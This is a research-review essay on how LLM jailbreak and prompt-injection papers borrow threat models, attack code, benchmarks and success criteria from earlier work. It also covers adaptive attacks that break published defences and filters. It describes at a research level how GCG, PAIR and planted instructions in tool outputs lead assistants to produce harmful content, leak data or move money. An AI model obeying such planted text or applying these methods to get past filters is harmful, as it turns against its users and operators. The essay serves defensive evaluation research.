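# How inherited threat models spread through citation chains in LLM security research

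## Threat models and how one paper takes them from another

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that write text in reply to text, and their developers train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Much of the research on their security deals with two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants text, for instance in a web page or an email, that makes a model act against the intent of its user or operator. Papers on both subjects propose and test attacks or defences, and each test needs a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Researchers can develop a threat model for the system they are studying or take one from a paper they cite.

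*TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took its threat model from an earlier defence paper, *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025). *TERM* proposes a jailbreak defence that monitors how a model spreads its attention while it writes and damps part of the model's internal activity when the pattern drifts. Its account of the evaluation begins "Following prior work" and cites *AdaSteer*. Both papers use the same seven attacks, the same three target models, and GPT-4o to judge which attacks succeeded.

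The two papers also report nearly the same numbers. Both give average scores for three models, each tested undefended and with seven existing defences, and all 24 averages agree to the second decimal place. One of the individual scores behind them differs, and the later paper's figure fits the average, so the earlier one looks like a misprint. Zhao and colleagues switched off random sampling, so either a careful rerun on the same inputs or copying could reproduce their results exactly. On this test the new defence blocked 97.00%, 98.43% and 89.29% of attacks on the three models, compared with 91.86%, 91.71% and 85.86% for AdaSteer. These gains were measured against a set of attacks that somebody else had assembled a year and a half earlier.

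### The four parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and how the attacker will proceed. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, name the parts goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The scheme is older than LLM research. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of attacks on machine learning, puts it into a formula. Let *θ* stand for what the attacker knows, Φ(*D*) for all the changes the attacker is able to make to some starting inputs *D*, and *A*(*D*′, *θ*) for how well a changed set of inputs *D*′ serves the attacker's goal. The best strategy is then

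*D*\* = the *D*′ in Φ(*D*) for which *A*(*D*′, *θ*) is largest.

Strategy therefore follows from the other three parts. An attacker who learns that a new defence is in place has a different *θ*, and the inputs that worked best before may no longer be the best ones. A researcher who reuses finished attack inputs is using ones that were optimized for an earlier attacker.

Neither of the two jailbreak papers states all four parts of a threat model. Zhao and colleagues define the goal, a harmful answer that gets past the model's safeguards, but not what the attacker knows or has access to. Dang and colleagues describe the model and the defence but no attacker. A reader can still infer the attacker from the tests. The left column below shows the result for one of the seven attacks, an automated method called GCG. The right column shows a prompt injection against an email assistant, taken from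 *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *PIShield* presents a detector for planted instructions and states a threat model.

| | Jailbreak (GCG, as Dang and colleagues use it) | Prompt injection (Zou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The user | Somebody who can get text into the user's email |
| Opponent or victim | The developer, whose rules the user evades | The user, whose assistant takes orders from a stranger |
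| Goal | A harmful answer that the model should refuse | The assistant does the attacker's task, such as extracting private data |
| Knowledge | The model's internals, but nothing about the defence | The model behind the assistant, the user's instruction and the detector's internals |
| Capabilities | Writes the user's message | Changes the data that the assistant reads |
| Strategy | Prepares a message by automated search and sends the same one whatever the defence | Plants an instruction and, in the hardest test, tunes it against the detector |

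A defence should respond differently to jailbreaks and prompt injections. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that refusal is often the right response to a jailbreak, because the request itself is hostile. In a prompt injection, the user's request is legitimate, and a defence that drops it along with the planted text has failed the user. The categories do overlap, since *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats jailbreaking as one possible aim of a prompt injection, alongside stealing data or misusing the model's tools.

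### Scores, access and adaptation

Researchers typically test a new defence by running a set of attacks against it and against some baselines, which are earlier methods included for comparison. The test cases often come from a benchmark, a published set of cases with a scoring rule. A judge, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether each attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases judged successful, so 30 successes in 100 cases give an ASR of 30%. Defence papers such as *TERM* often report the reverse, the share of attacks that failed.

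An attack's measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran one attack on three models with 50 requests and scored the results in several ways. A program that counted any response without a known refusal phrase as a success found 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96.0%. A language model that also checked whether the response was specific and convincing found 4, or 2.7%. When the researchers read 50 responses from one of the models, they found that 31 only restated the request without answering it. The choice of judge therefore defines part of the attacker's goal. Under the phrase-matching rule, that goal is to avoid a refusal, whether or not the response is helpful.

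Papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge in terms of access. White-box access means full knowledge of a model's internals, while black-box access means only the ability to send inputs and see outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides the black-box case further, because some systems also return the probabilities the model gave to each possible word, which help an attacker search for inputs that work. *Wild Patterns* points out that even a black-box attacker knows what a system is for, and so has a fair idea of the data behind it.

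Whether the attacker knows about the defence is a separate matter. A static test uses attacks fixed before the defence existed, while an adaptive attacker designs or tunes attacks against the particular defence under test. GCG in the test by Dang and colleagues is both white-box and static, because the method exploits the model's internals but every defence on a given model faces the same inputs. The adaptive attackers of He and colleagues have only black-box access, and they revise their attacks after watching what the defended system does.

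He and colleagues tested existing defences against prompt injection on a small model. Taking the most successful attack on each defence, they found an average attack success rate of 21.7% with static attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. Some of that gap may be an artefact of how the cases were chosen. The static figure comes from 420 cases, while the adaptive figure comes from 40 that the researchers picked from among the vulnerable ones, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have cost too much.

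### Four routes of inheritance

An inherited threat model is one that a researcher takes from an earlier paper without arguing afresh that it fits the new case. A citation chain is a sequence of papers in which each cites the one before and takes something from it. A paper can take wording, data, code or a rule for counting successes, and these carry different assumptions about the attacker.

Wording is the easiest sign of an inherited threat model to spot. Zou and colleagues write that their threat model "is the same as previous studies" and cite eight sources, among them a company's blog post and an industry list of risks. He and colleagues "adopt the standard PI threat model", with three citations. *ARGUS* (2025), on attacks hidden in images, video and audio, describes its setup as matching most research on the subject. But a word like "standard" can evidently refer to different attackers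 in different papers. The attacker in *ARGUS* cannot see the application's internals. The one that He and colleagues call standard knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, and the one in *PIShield* has white-box access to the detector.

A paper can cite a predecessor without inheriting its threat model. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier work that let the attacker alter the external environment at will, rejects that assumption because it overstates what a real attacker could do, and limits the attacker to realistic points of entry. A paper can also inherit only part of a threat model. Zou and colleagues take the attacker's capabilities from previous studies but give their own reason for assuming so much knowledge, which is that they are building a defence.

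A paper that reuses a dataset of harmful requests also inherits the attacker's goal, which is to get whatever is requested, whether or not that resembles what people attempting jailbreaks are after. Zhao and colleagues built their jailbreaks from 100 requests in AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions that Andy Zou and colleagues (not Wei Zou of *PIShield*) released in 2023. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 requests from the same collection. The choice of 50 came from an earlier paper by Patrick Chao and colleagues, who wanted to remove near-duplicates.

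A paper that reuses released attack code also takes on most of the rest of the threat model: the access the attack needs, the changes it makes to an input and how long it runs before stopping. Zhao and colleagues produced six of their seven attacks with EasyJailbreak, a public toolkit. The default number of search steps in such code amounts to an assumption about how much time and computing power the attacker has.

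Finally, a paper can take its success criterion from another. The phrase-matching rule that Nguyen and colleagues examined goes back to the 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o whether an answer explicitly rejects the request. Under that rule, a rambling answer without a refusal counts against the defence, even though it would be useless to an attacker.

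A paper can take its attacker from an earlier paper by reusing that paper's data, code and criterion, without describing the attacker at all. Dang and colleagues do this. Their scores match the earlier ones so closely that their attacker presumably wants what the AdvBench requests ask for and works with what the toolkit offers. This attacker does not know about their defence. They do not present any of this as a threat model, but it determines what their 97% means. They come closest in their conclusion, which leaves "stronger threat models, including adaptive and multi-turn attacks" to future work.

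A paper can state a threat model without testing all of it. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), another jailbreak defence, distinguishes three attackers of increasing strength. Its experiments use fixed attacks, so they directly measure only the attacker who is unaware of the defence, as the paper acknowledges in its threat-model section.

An inherited threat model does not always lead to an easy test. Zou and colleagues said their threat model was the same as everyone else's, but they attacked their own detector with white-box access, and it missed at most 2% of the planted instructions. They still borrowed part of the attacker, running the search on public GCG code at its default settings for 100 rounds, whereas GCG as Nasr and colleagues describe it takes 500. The attacker's aim was new but the effort was modest, so the result is good evidence that the detector withstands that much effort and weaker evidence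 that it withstands more.

### When reuse becomes lock-in

Most reuse in science is harmless, and some of it is necessary. Dang and colleagues give a sound reason for their fixed inputs. If every defence faces the same attacks, differences in the scores come from the defences and not from luck in the choice of prompts. Laboratories gain little by inventing their own attackers just to be original.

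Lock-in, in a narrower sense, means that a convention persists after its faults are known, because each researcher would find it hard to abandon. Researchers who use a weak test because nobody has yet shown it to be weak are not locked in, since they are mistaken but free to change. Nor are researchers who know the faults but keep the test out of carelessness or because it answers their question well enough.

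Researchers who change the attacker can no longer compare their new scores with published ones and must rerun every baseline. Adaptive attacks also take a lot of computation and effort. GCG in its original form sends the target 512 queries at each of its 500 steps, or about 256,000 queries for a single short attack text. Nasr et al. add that existing automated attacks need extensive tuning and that skilled humans still beat them. He et al. reduced the workload by cutting 420 cases to 40, which shows that a research group can do part of this testing, but that the resources required affect what it tests.

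A single paper can hardly prove lock-in. *TERM* appeared about a year after Nasr and colleagues published their criticism of static tests and does not cite it, though its authors plainly know that adaptive attacks exist. They give comparability as the reason for using fixed inputs and do not mention how hard it would be to switch. This is as consistent with ordinary habit as with lock-in. Telling the two apart requires evidence about many papers over time, and about what happened when someone made switching easier.

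Researchers also disagree about whether borrowed attackers are a problem, and what kind of problem. Nasr and colleagues argue that they are too weak, because a defence that stops old prompts and generic attack code may still fail against someone who sets out to break it. Apruzzese and colleagues, who surveyed 88 papers from leading security conferences, argue that the attackers in research are unrealistic, because real ones mostly use simple tactics and consider the cost of an attack. Nguyen and colleagues criticise the scores but accept the argument for sharing an attacker, which is that researchers can tell whether one defence beats another only if both have faced comparable attacks.

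## Where the usual attackers in jailbreak and prompt-injection papers came from

Much of the usual set of tools for testing jailbreaks comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues, July 2023), which introduced a collection of harmful requests (AdvBench), an automated attack (GCG) and a way of counting successes. Later researchers adopted these separately, so a paper may use the same requests as earlier work with a different attack, or the same attack with a different way of counting successes. Prompt-injection tests come from more scattered sources, starting in 2022 with an attacker who was not a third party.

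### The jailbreak chain

Andy Zou and colleagues borrowed part of their threat model, writing that their setting "mirrors that of related work in jailbreaking" and citing two papers from earlier in 2023. In that setting, the attacker is a user who types a request to a chatbot and controls only that message. But they also argue that this attacker suits the problem. Earlier research on fooling classifiers had mostly followed the small-perturbation rule, which lets the attacker change a given input only within a fixed mathematical distance. This keeps changes to images invisible, but people can see every changed word in a text, so researchers had to add conditions, such as allowing only synonyms. Attacks on chatbots need no such conditions, because no wording of the message should get harmful content out of the chatbot. They call their threat model "substantially more clear-cut than in other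 attacks".

GCG searches for text to add to a request, and it needs white-box access. The team ran it on open models, whose internals anyone can inspect, and then tried the resulting texts on closed ones. The attack succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2, counting a request as broken if any of several prepared texts worked. The now usual 500 steps come from a comparison of search methods, in which GCG and AutoPrompt, the older method it modifies, were both given that many. Success on closed models rose during the first half of a run and then began to fall, so 500 steps was not the best setting for every purpose.

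An uncensored open model generated most of AdvBench. The researchers wrote 50 requests themselves, then showed the model five examples at a time and had it produce ten more per round until they had about 500. They used these requests because most models decline them when asked directly, and they wanted to avoid debate about what a model ought to refuse. Such requests are enough to show that an attack can override refusals, regardless of who might actually make them. The researchers also expected that the benchmark might need adjusting as developers changed what their models prohibit.

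The GCG paper counts an attack as successful if the model makes "a reasonable attempt at executing the behavior", and says a person may have to judge this. Later papers credit it with the cruder phrase-matching rule. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an early study of defences by Neel Jain and colleagues, lists 29 refusal phrases for this rule. It also keeps GCG's default settings and changes only the models the search runs on. The passage describing these choices gives no reason for them other than following the GCG paper.

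*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey et al., 2023) changed far more. In its attack, PAIR, one language model keeps rewriting a request until another answers it. PAIR needs only black-box access, sends at most 60 queries and produces readable prose. The paper explains each of these changes by noting that attacks like GCG need white-box access and hundreds of thousands of queries, and often produce text that people cannot interpret.

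"Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" uses only 50 requests from AdvBench because the full set is repetitive, with 24 entries asking for instructions to build a bomb. It uses GPT-4 to score each response from 1 to 10 and counts only a 10 as a jailbreak, on the ground that it is hard to list every phrase or criterion that would identify one.

In other places, the PAIR paper followed custom. It considered only Llama 2 and Vicuna for the rewriting model because the two "are prevalent in the literature". Its baseline was GCG, which it describes as the state of the art, run at default settings. GCG's budget was more than 4,000 times PAIR's. PAIR still did about as well on Vicuna (100% against 98%), but it did much worse on Llama 2 (10% against 54%).

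A later version of the paper reprints the phrase list, again crediting it to Andy Zou and his co-authors. This list has 50 entries, including one repeat, and contains "awesome coffee" and "self-care", which are not among the 29 phrases. The caption also states the rule backwards, so that a response containing one of the phrases would count as a jailbreak. Researchers who cite the same criterion may therefore be judging responses in different ways.

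In February 2024, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tabulated ten papers on automated attacks and found at least nine different ways of testing them. Of the eight papers listed after the one that introduced GCG, five ran GCG as a baseline, three used AdvBench or the 50 requests from it, and one used the phrase list. In this small sample, the attack had spread further than the requests, and the requests further than the phrase list used to judge responses. Mazeika and his co-authors complained that the comparisons hardly overlapped, so nobody could rank the attacks, and were not worried about too much borrowing.

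They responded by writing 510 new requests, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies. They modelled 200 of these on older collections, including AdvBench and the set from a 2023 competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge (TDC). The rest depart from the older pattern: 100 refer to a supporting text, 110 come with an image and 100 ask for copyrighted material. The supporting texts and images are meant to make the answers worth having. One of the researchers looked up 20 random AdvBench requests on Google and could answer half of them that way, compared with none of 20 requests that had a supporting text. This is a rough check by one person on a small sample, but it suggests that many successful jailbreaks on AdvBench would gain an attacker very little.

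Mazeika and colleagues also fixed the length of the responses they scored. Under phrase matching, length alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. They trained their own judge and objected that PAIR and a successor had used the same judge both to guide the attack and to score it. They kept the leniency about quality from 2023, so a clear attempt counted as a success even if its code did not run, because they wanted to measure a model's safeguards separately from its competence.

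*HarmBench* can accommodate attackers with white-box access, black-box access or no access at all, but its own comparison of 18 attacks on 33 models covers only defences built into the model. The paper leaves out filters and other defences that sit around a model, on the grounds that testing them properly takes adaptive attacks, which are "highly specific to the individual defense". A model can be tested more easily with "a pre-existing battery of attacks".

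Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) drew more directly on existing collections for *JailbreakBench*. Of their 100 requests, 18% come from AdvBench, 27% come from TDC and HarmBench, and 55% are new. They wanted distinct requests that a model could fulfil, because many existing sets contained duplicates or impossible tasks. They also compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 cases. The phrase list agreed with the experts 56.0% of the time, and Llama-3-70B agreed 90.7% of the time. GPT-4 did about as well as Llama, but they preferred Llama because its weights are public and its behaviour will not change.

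GCG stayed in use through all these revisions, and *JailbreakBench* runs it with its 2023 default settings, but its reported success rate fell. Against the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, GCG succeeded in 56% of cases in the original paper, 54% in the PAIR paper, 31.8% in *HarmBench* and 3% in *JailbreakBench*. The last paper attributes its lower figures to harder requests and a stricter judge, but its own data leave some doubt. GCG succeeded on only one of the 18 requests taken from AdvBench (6%), so new requests can hardly account for the whole drop. The GPT-4 judge from the PAIR paper also wrongly reported success about as rarely as the new judge (10.0% against 11.6%). Some other difference in the set-up probably contributed, but whatever the cause, an attack's name and default settings do not determine how strong the attacker is.

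*JailbreakBench* also made finished attacks easier to reuse. Its repository stores the texts that each attack produced, so that others can reproduce results and build defences. *JailbreakBench* tested five defences with texts prepared for the undefended models. One of them, a filter for unnatural text, cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 80% to 3%. The paper calls this kind of test "possibly the simplest type of evaluation" and says that a proper evaluation should use adaptive attacks. Within two months of the first release, other groups were using the stored texts, the requests or the judge's instructions.

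Many of the same people worked on several papers in this chain. Andy Zou and Zifan Wang also worked on *HarmBench*, and PAIR's six authors all worked on *JailbreakBench*. The people who revised the tests had often built the earlier ones and knew their faults.

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues were still using the 50 requests, "following Chao et al.", and repeated the original reason for using them. They also kept the phrase list, but as one of three judges in a study of how much the judge matters. Two of their three target models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, also date from 2023. They cut the attack budgets to suit their models and computing power, giving GCG 250 steps instead of 500 and PAIR at most nine responses instead of 60.

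| Paper | Goal | Access | Attempts | Test set | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andy Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Any real attempt at a harmful request | White-box, with results then tried on closed models | 500 steps of 512 candidates | AdvBench, about 500 requests | A reasonable attempt; later papers cite a phrase list |
| Chao and colleagues, 2023 (PAIR) | A full and detailed harmful answer | Black-box | At most 60 queries | 50 requests from AdvBench | 10 out of 10 from GPT-4 |
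| Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | A clear attempt at the request | White-box, black-box or none | Depends on the attack | 510 requests, 200 of them modelled on older sets | A purpose-trained judge; text matching for copyright |
| *JailbreakBench*, 2024 | A specific harmful answer | Any, but the attacker may not alter the system prompt or start the model's response | No limit | 100 requests: 18 from AdvBench, 27 from TDC and HarmBench, 55 new | Llama-3-70B |
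| Nguyen and colleagues, 2026 | Depends on the judge | White-box and black-box | 250 steps for GCG, up to nine responses for PAIR | The same 50 requests | Phrase list, trained classifier and Qwen3 |

### The prompt-injection chain

In *Ignore Previous Prompt*, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) studied applications that wrap a user's text in a fixed instruction, such as an instruction to translate it. The attacker was the application's user, and the victim was its operator. The attacker wanted the model either to print a chosen phrase or to reveal the hidden instruction. The inputs were short and hand-written, and Perez and Ribeiro stressed that writing them took little skill. This threat model was reasonable in 2022, when the user was often the only outsider whose text reached the model.

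Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, moved the attacker out of the conversation. Chatbots had begun to search the web and read documents, so a stranger could plant text where a model would later retrieve it. The user became a victim, and the attacker's possible aims widened to include theft of personal data, fraud and the spread of false information. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing Chat and on applications they had built. They aimed to show that the danger existed and did not offer a standard set of cases with a success rate.

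Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, explaining that earlier work consisted of case studies. The benchmark has five hand-written attacks, including one that follows Perez and Ribeiro and one that combines several of the others. They tested these attacks on ten models and seven ordinary language tasks, such as detecting spam or judging whether a review is positive. The attacker tries to make an application built for one task perform another. Because the tasks have known answers, a program can score the result without anyone having to judge what counts as harm, but this makes the attacker's goal much narrower. Making a spam filter classify reviews is a convenient stand-in for stealing a user's data, but the two attacks may not be equally hard to stop.

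Two defences from 2024, StruQ and SecAlign, narrowed the attacker's goal again. Both train a model to obey instructions in a trusted part of its input and ignore those in the data. Sizhe Chen was the first author of both papers, and their main security tests used general-purpose instructions and an attacker who wants the model to print one fixed word, which a program can check for. The hand-written attacks were of kinds that Liu and his co-authors had catalogued, but both papers also ran GCG with white-box access to the defended model. This brought the default attack of jailbreak research into prompt-injection research. StruQ found that GCG succeeded far more often than the hand-written attacks.

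That distinction can disappear when others cite the results. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a literature review, reports that attacks on StruQ succeed less than 2% of the time and that SecAlign cut attack success from 96% to 2%, but it omits which attacks these were. The review is careless with numbers in general, as its abstract counts 42 attack techniques and 18 defences while its introduction counts 31 and 12. Still, a researcher who took the StruQ and SecAlign figures from it would not know what kind of attacker they assume.

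AgentDojo (2024), by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, returned to an outside attacker with a practical aim. It simulates an assistant that uses tools to handle email, bank payments, travel bookings and workplace messages, with 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. The attacker controls some of the text that the tools return and wants the assistant to do something specific, such as send money or pass on private information. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the assistant did it, so no judge has to interpret the model's words.

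AgentDojo's best-known built-in attack is a hand-written message that the benchmark inserts at predefined places. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the user's name and which model is in use. The paper presents AgentDojo as an environment to which others would add new tasks and attacks, including adaptive ones, and explicitly not as a static test suite. A researcher who runs only the supplied messages against a new defence is nevertheless using AgentDojo as a static test suite.

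Later defences have used AgentDojo in different ways. PromptArmor (2025), which uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, reports an attack success rate below 1% on it. Maloyan and Namiot note that tests of PromptArmor against adaptive attacks remain limited, so the figure mostly describes an attacker who does not know about the defence. CaMeL (2025) restricts by design what retrieved data can make an assistant do, and its headline figure is that the assistant completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under those restrictions. It uses the tasks to measure usefulness, and its security claim depends much less on the attacks supplied with AgentDojo.

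| Paper | Goal | Access | Attempts | Test set | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Ribeiro, 2022 | Print a chosen phrase or reveal the hidden instruction | The user's own text box | Hand-written inputs, no search | Simple GPT-3 applications | The output matches the phrase or the instruction |
| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | Data theft, fraud, false information and others | Text that the application retrieves | Not fixed | Demonstrations on Bing Chat and purpose-built applications | The demonstration works |
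| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | Make the application do a different task | Text in the application's data | Five hand-written attacks, no search | Open-Prompt-Injection, seven language tasks | Correct answers on the attacker's task |
| StruQ and SecAlign, 2024 | Print a fixed word | Text in the data; white-box for GCG | Hand-written attacks, plus GCG's search | General-purpose instructions | The word appears in the response |
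| AgentDojo, 2024 | A specific harmful action | Text that tools return | Supplied messages, open to additions | 629 cases in simulated workplaces | A program checks the simulated accounts |

### Agents, closed systems and human attackers

The requests in AdvBench and the injected tasks in Open-Prompt-Injection call for text. That suited the chatbots of 2023, although Andy Zou and colleagues already expected the risks to grow with "systems that take autonomous actions based on LLMs". According to Maloyan and Namiot, programming assistants began to read files, run commands and browse the web on their own in 2024. The pair's threat model distinguishes attackers by what they control. The weakest can plant content in code repositories or web pages. A stronger one can also publish tools and extensions for the assistant, and the strongest can intercept network traffic as well. The attacker in AgentDojo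 resembles the weakest, because the benchmark treats the tools themselves as trustworthy.

White-box access made sense in 2023, when researchers could use an open model to prepare attacks on a closed one. Even then, GCG's success on OpenAI's models may have been partly luck. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses, and Andy Zou and his co-authors suspected that this helped the attacks transfer. Closed systems also change while people are studying them. In *JailbreakBench*, attacks that GCG had prepared on Vicuna worked on GPT-3.5 for 47% of requests. After the team released the attacks, GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models dropped to about 5%, probably because the company had patched the models. The success rate of a stored attack on a closed system therefore depends partly on whether the provider has already seen it.

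The 2023 paper calls people who try to trick a model by hand "ultimately the primary mode for attacking such models", and it never claims that an automated search resembles the typical attacker. In a small trial, one of its authors took the requests on which GCG had failed against GPT-3.5, spent up to 30 seconds rewording each, and got nearly all of them through. Later papers did not adopt this kind of human attacker as a baseline. *JailbreakBench* observes that research "has largely pivoted toward automating" such work because collecting hand-written jailbreaks takes so long. Its own human baseline is one popular template from a public website, with nobody revising it when it fails. The template succeeded on 90% of requests with Vicuna and on none with Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

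## The view that borrowed attackers are too weak

Researchers in cryptography and computer security usually assume that an attacker knows a system's design and will choose whatever attack works best against it. Nasr and colleagues trace this assumption to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883, and apply it to language models. In their view, a defence is only as good as its result against the strongest attacker who knows how it works. Testing a defence with attacks that predate it cannot show how it would do against such an attacker, because nobody designed those attacks to find its weak points.

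They also explain how LLM researchers came to rely on such attacks. In research on image classifiers, simple programs that needed little compute found successful attacks more reliably than people did, so strong tests were easy to run. Automated attacks on language models were slower and needed more compute, so researchers settled for a fixed collection of old prompts, or for a general-purpose attack program such as GCG, run with little compute and not adapted to the defence under test.

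Nasr and colleagues conclude that the testing of LLM defences is "strictly worse" than testing in adversarial machine learning was a decade earlier. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, described that earlier testing less favourably in 2020. In *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving*, he recalled that researchers on image defences had often shown only that existing attacks failed. Nasr and colleagues now make much the same criticism of LLM researchers. All but three of the newer papers Carlini examined in 2020 did include an adaptive attack, although he and his collaborators still broke every defence they selected. The claim that LLM testing is worse therefore fits a comparison with 2020 better than one with 2015.

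### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, published their study in October 2025 and later presented it at USENIX Security, a leading conference. They tried to break 12 well-known defences, chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Because the 12 are not a random sample, the results can't be used to estimate what share of all published defences would fail.

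Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimized to prevent harmful answers. Three others, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate filters that look for malicious text. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. The study tests RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection.

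Most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero, but some used stronger tests than others. MetaSecAlign's 2% came from the messages supplied with AgentDojo. StruQ's tests included GCG with white-box access. Data Sentinel trained its detector with adaptive attackers in mind, tested it against hand-written adaptive attacks and GCG, and found that it missed almost no attacks.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence using its original evaluation, sometimes adding a benchmark. They had three kinds of automated attack and a pool of human attackers, and used whichever they thought most likely to succeed. They checked successful attacks by hand to exclude any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring. Their attacks succeeded in every case they tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, in 98% of cases against RPO and in 96% against MetaSecAlign. Against Data Sentinel, their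 attacks made the model perform the attacker's task instead of the user's with more than 80% accuracy.

They tested each of the remaining seven defences with four models on the same 80 AgentDojo cases. The table gives the results for two of those models. The static attack is the best-known attack message supplied with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is an automated search that could make up to 800 attempts per case. The last column shows how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the assistant still completed.

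| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Tasks completed by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
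| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

PIGuard and MELON are the clearest evidence against static tests. On Gemini, both stopped the supplied message every time but failed against most adaptive attacks. By contrast, the supplied message succeeded on Gemini almost as often against Spotlighting and Model Armor as it did with no defence. The borrowed attack was enough to expose the weakness of those two defences, provided the researcher ran it on a model that was vulnerable to it.

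The supplied message never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a researcher who used this pairing could report a perfect score for any defence. The adaptive search also did less well on this model and never reached 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would close the gap, but they did not test this.

Most of the search's success came from repeated attempts and feedback rather than from knowledge of the defence. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when it had no information about the defence, and in 95% when it had MELON's paper and code. Keeping the defence secret would therefore have given some protection, but not much.

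### The human competition

Nasr and colleagues also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges based on AgentDojo and $20,000 in prizes. Participants knew what the planted text had to achieve, but not which model they faced or whether it had a defence. They could watch the assistant work, revise their text and try again. Together they beat every challenge and found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

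The researchers could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. People succeeded in all 29, and the search succeeded in 69%. But a scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, while the search had only one run at each. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Much of people's advantage as a group therefore came from having many participants.

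Most individual attempts failed. With MELON protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues warn against reading much into such averages, because many participants were beginners and some submitted the same thing repeatedly. Each defence in these comparisons was also tested on only one combination of user task and attacker's task. If one person can find a working text and reuse it, even one success matters. But a fall from 11.1% to 0.4% would still help a site that mostly faces casual attempts, and the researchers accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers.

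### Two earlier retests

Two smaller studies had reached similar conclusions earlier in 2025. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna 7B and six of them on one built on Llama 3 8B. They used 100 cases, half calling for a directly harmful action and half for data theft. With no defence, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded in 56% of cases on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent, and most defences reduced these rates. Adaptive attacks succeeded in more than 50% of cases against every defence on both agents.

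Their results also help to show whether the attacks worked because they were adapted to the defence or only because a program had optimized them. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) classes a test as non-adaptive if the researchers optimize the attack on an undefended model and then run it on the defended one. Zhan and colleagues ran both kinds of attack against two defences. On the Vicuna agent, with a filter for unnatural text, 24% of the non-adaptive attacks and 76% of the adaptive ones succeeded. On the Llama agent, with a defence that paraphrases incoming text, the rates were 8% and 54%. In most cases, the most effective attack on a defence was the one tuned to it.

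Zhan and colleagues gave their attacker white-box access to the agent and the defence, along with the full text of the prompts. They did not test combinations of defences or an attacker with only black-box access. They also used small models, so their figures are weak evidence about how well a large commercial system would resist attack.

In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) objected to both static attacks and the attacker's goal. On a scale from 0 to 1, GCG had scored 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign, MetaSecAlign's predecessor, but the attacker's goal in those tests was mainly to make the model print one fixed word. Jia and colleagues reran GCG with a variety of attacker tasks, using 50 cases from one benchmark and 25 from another.

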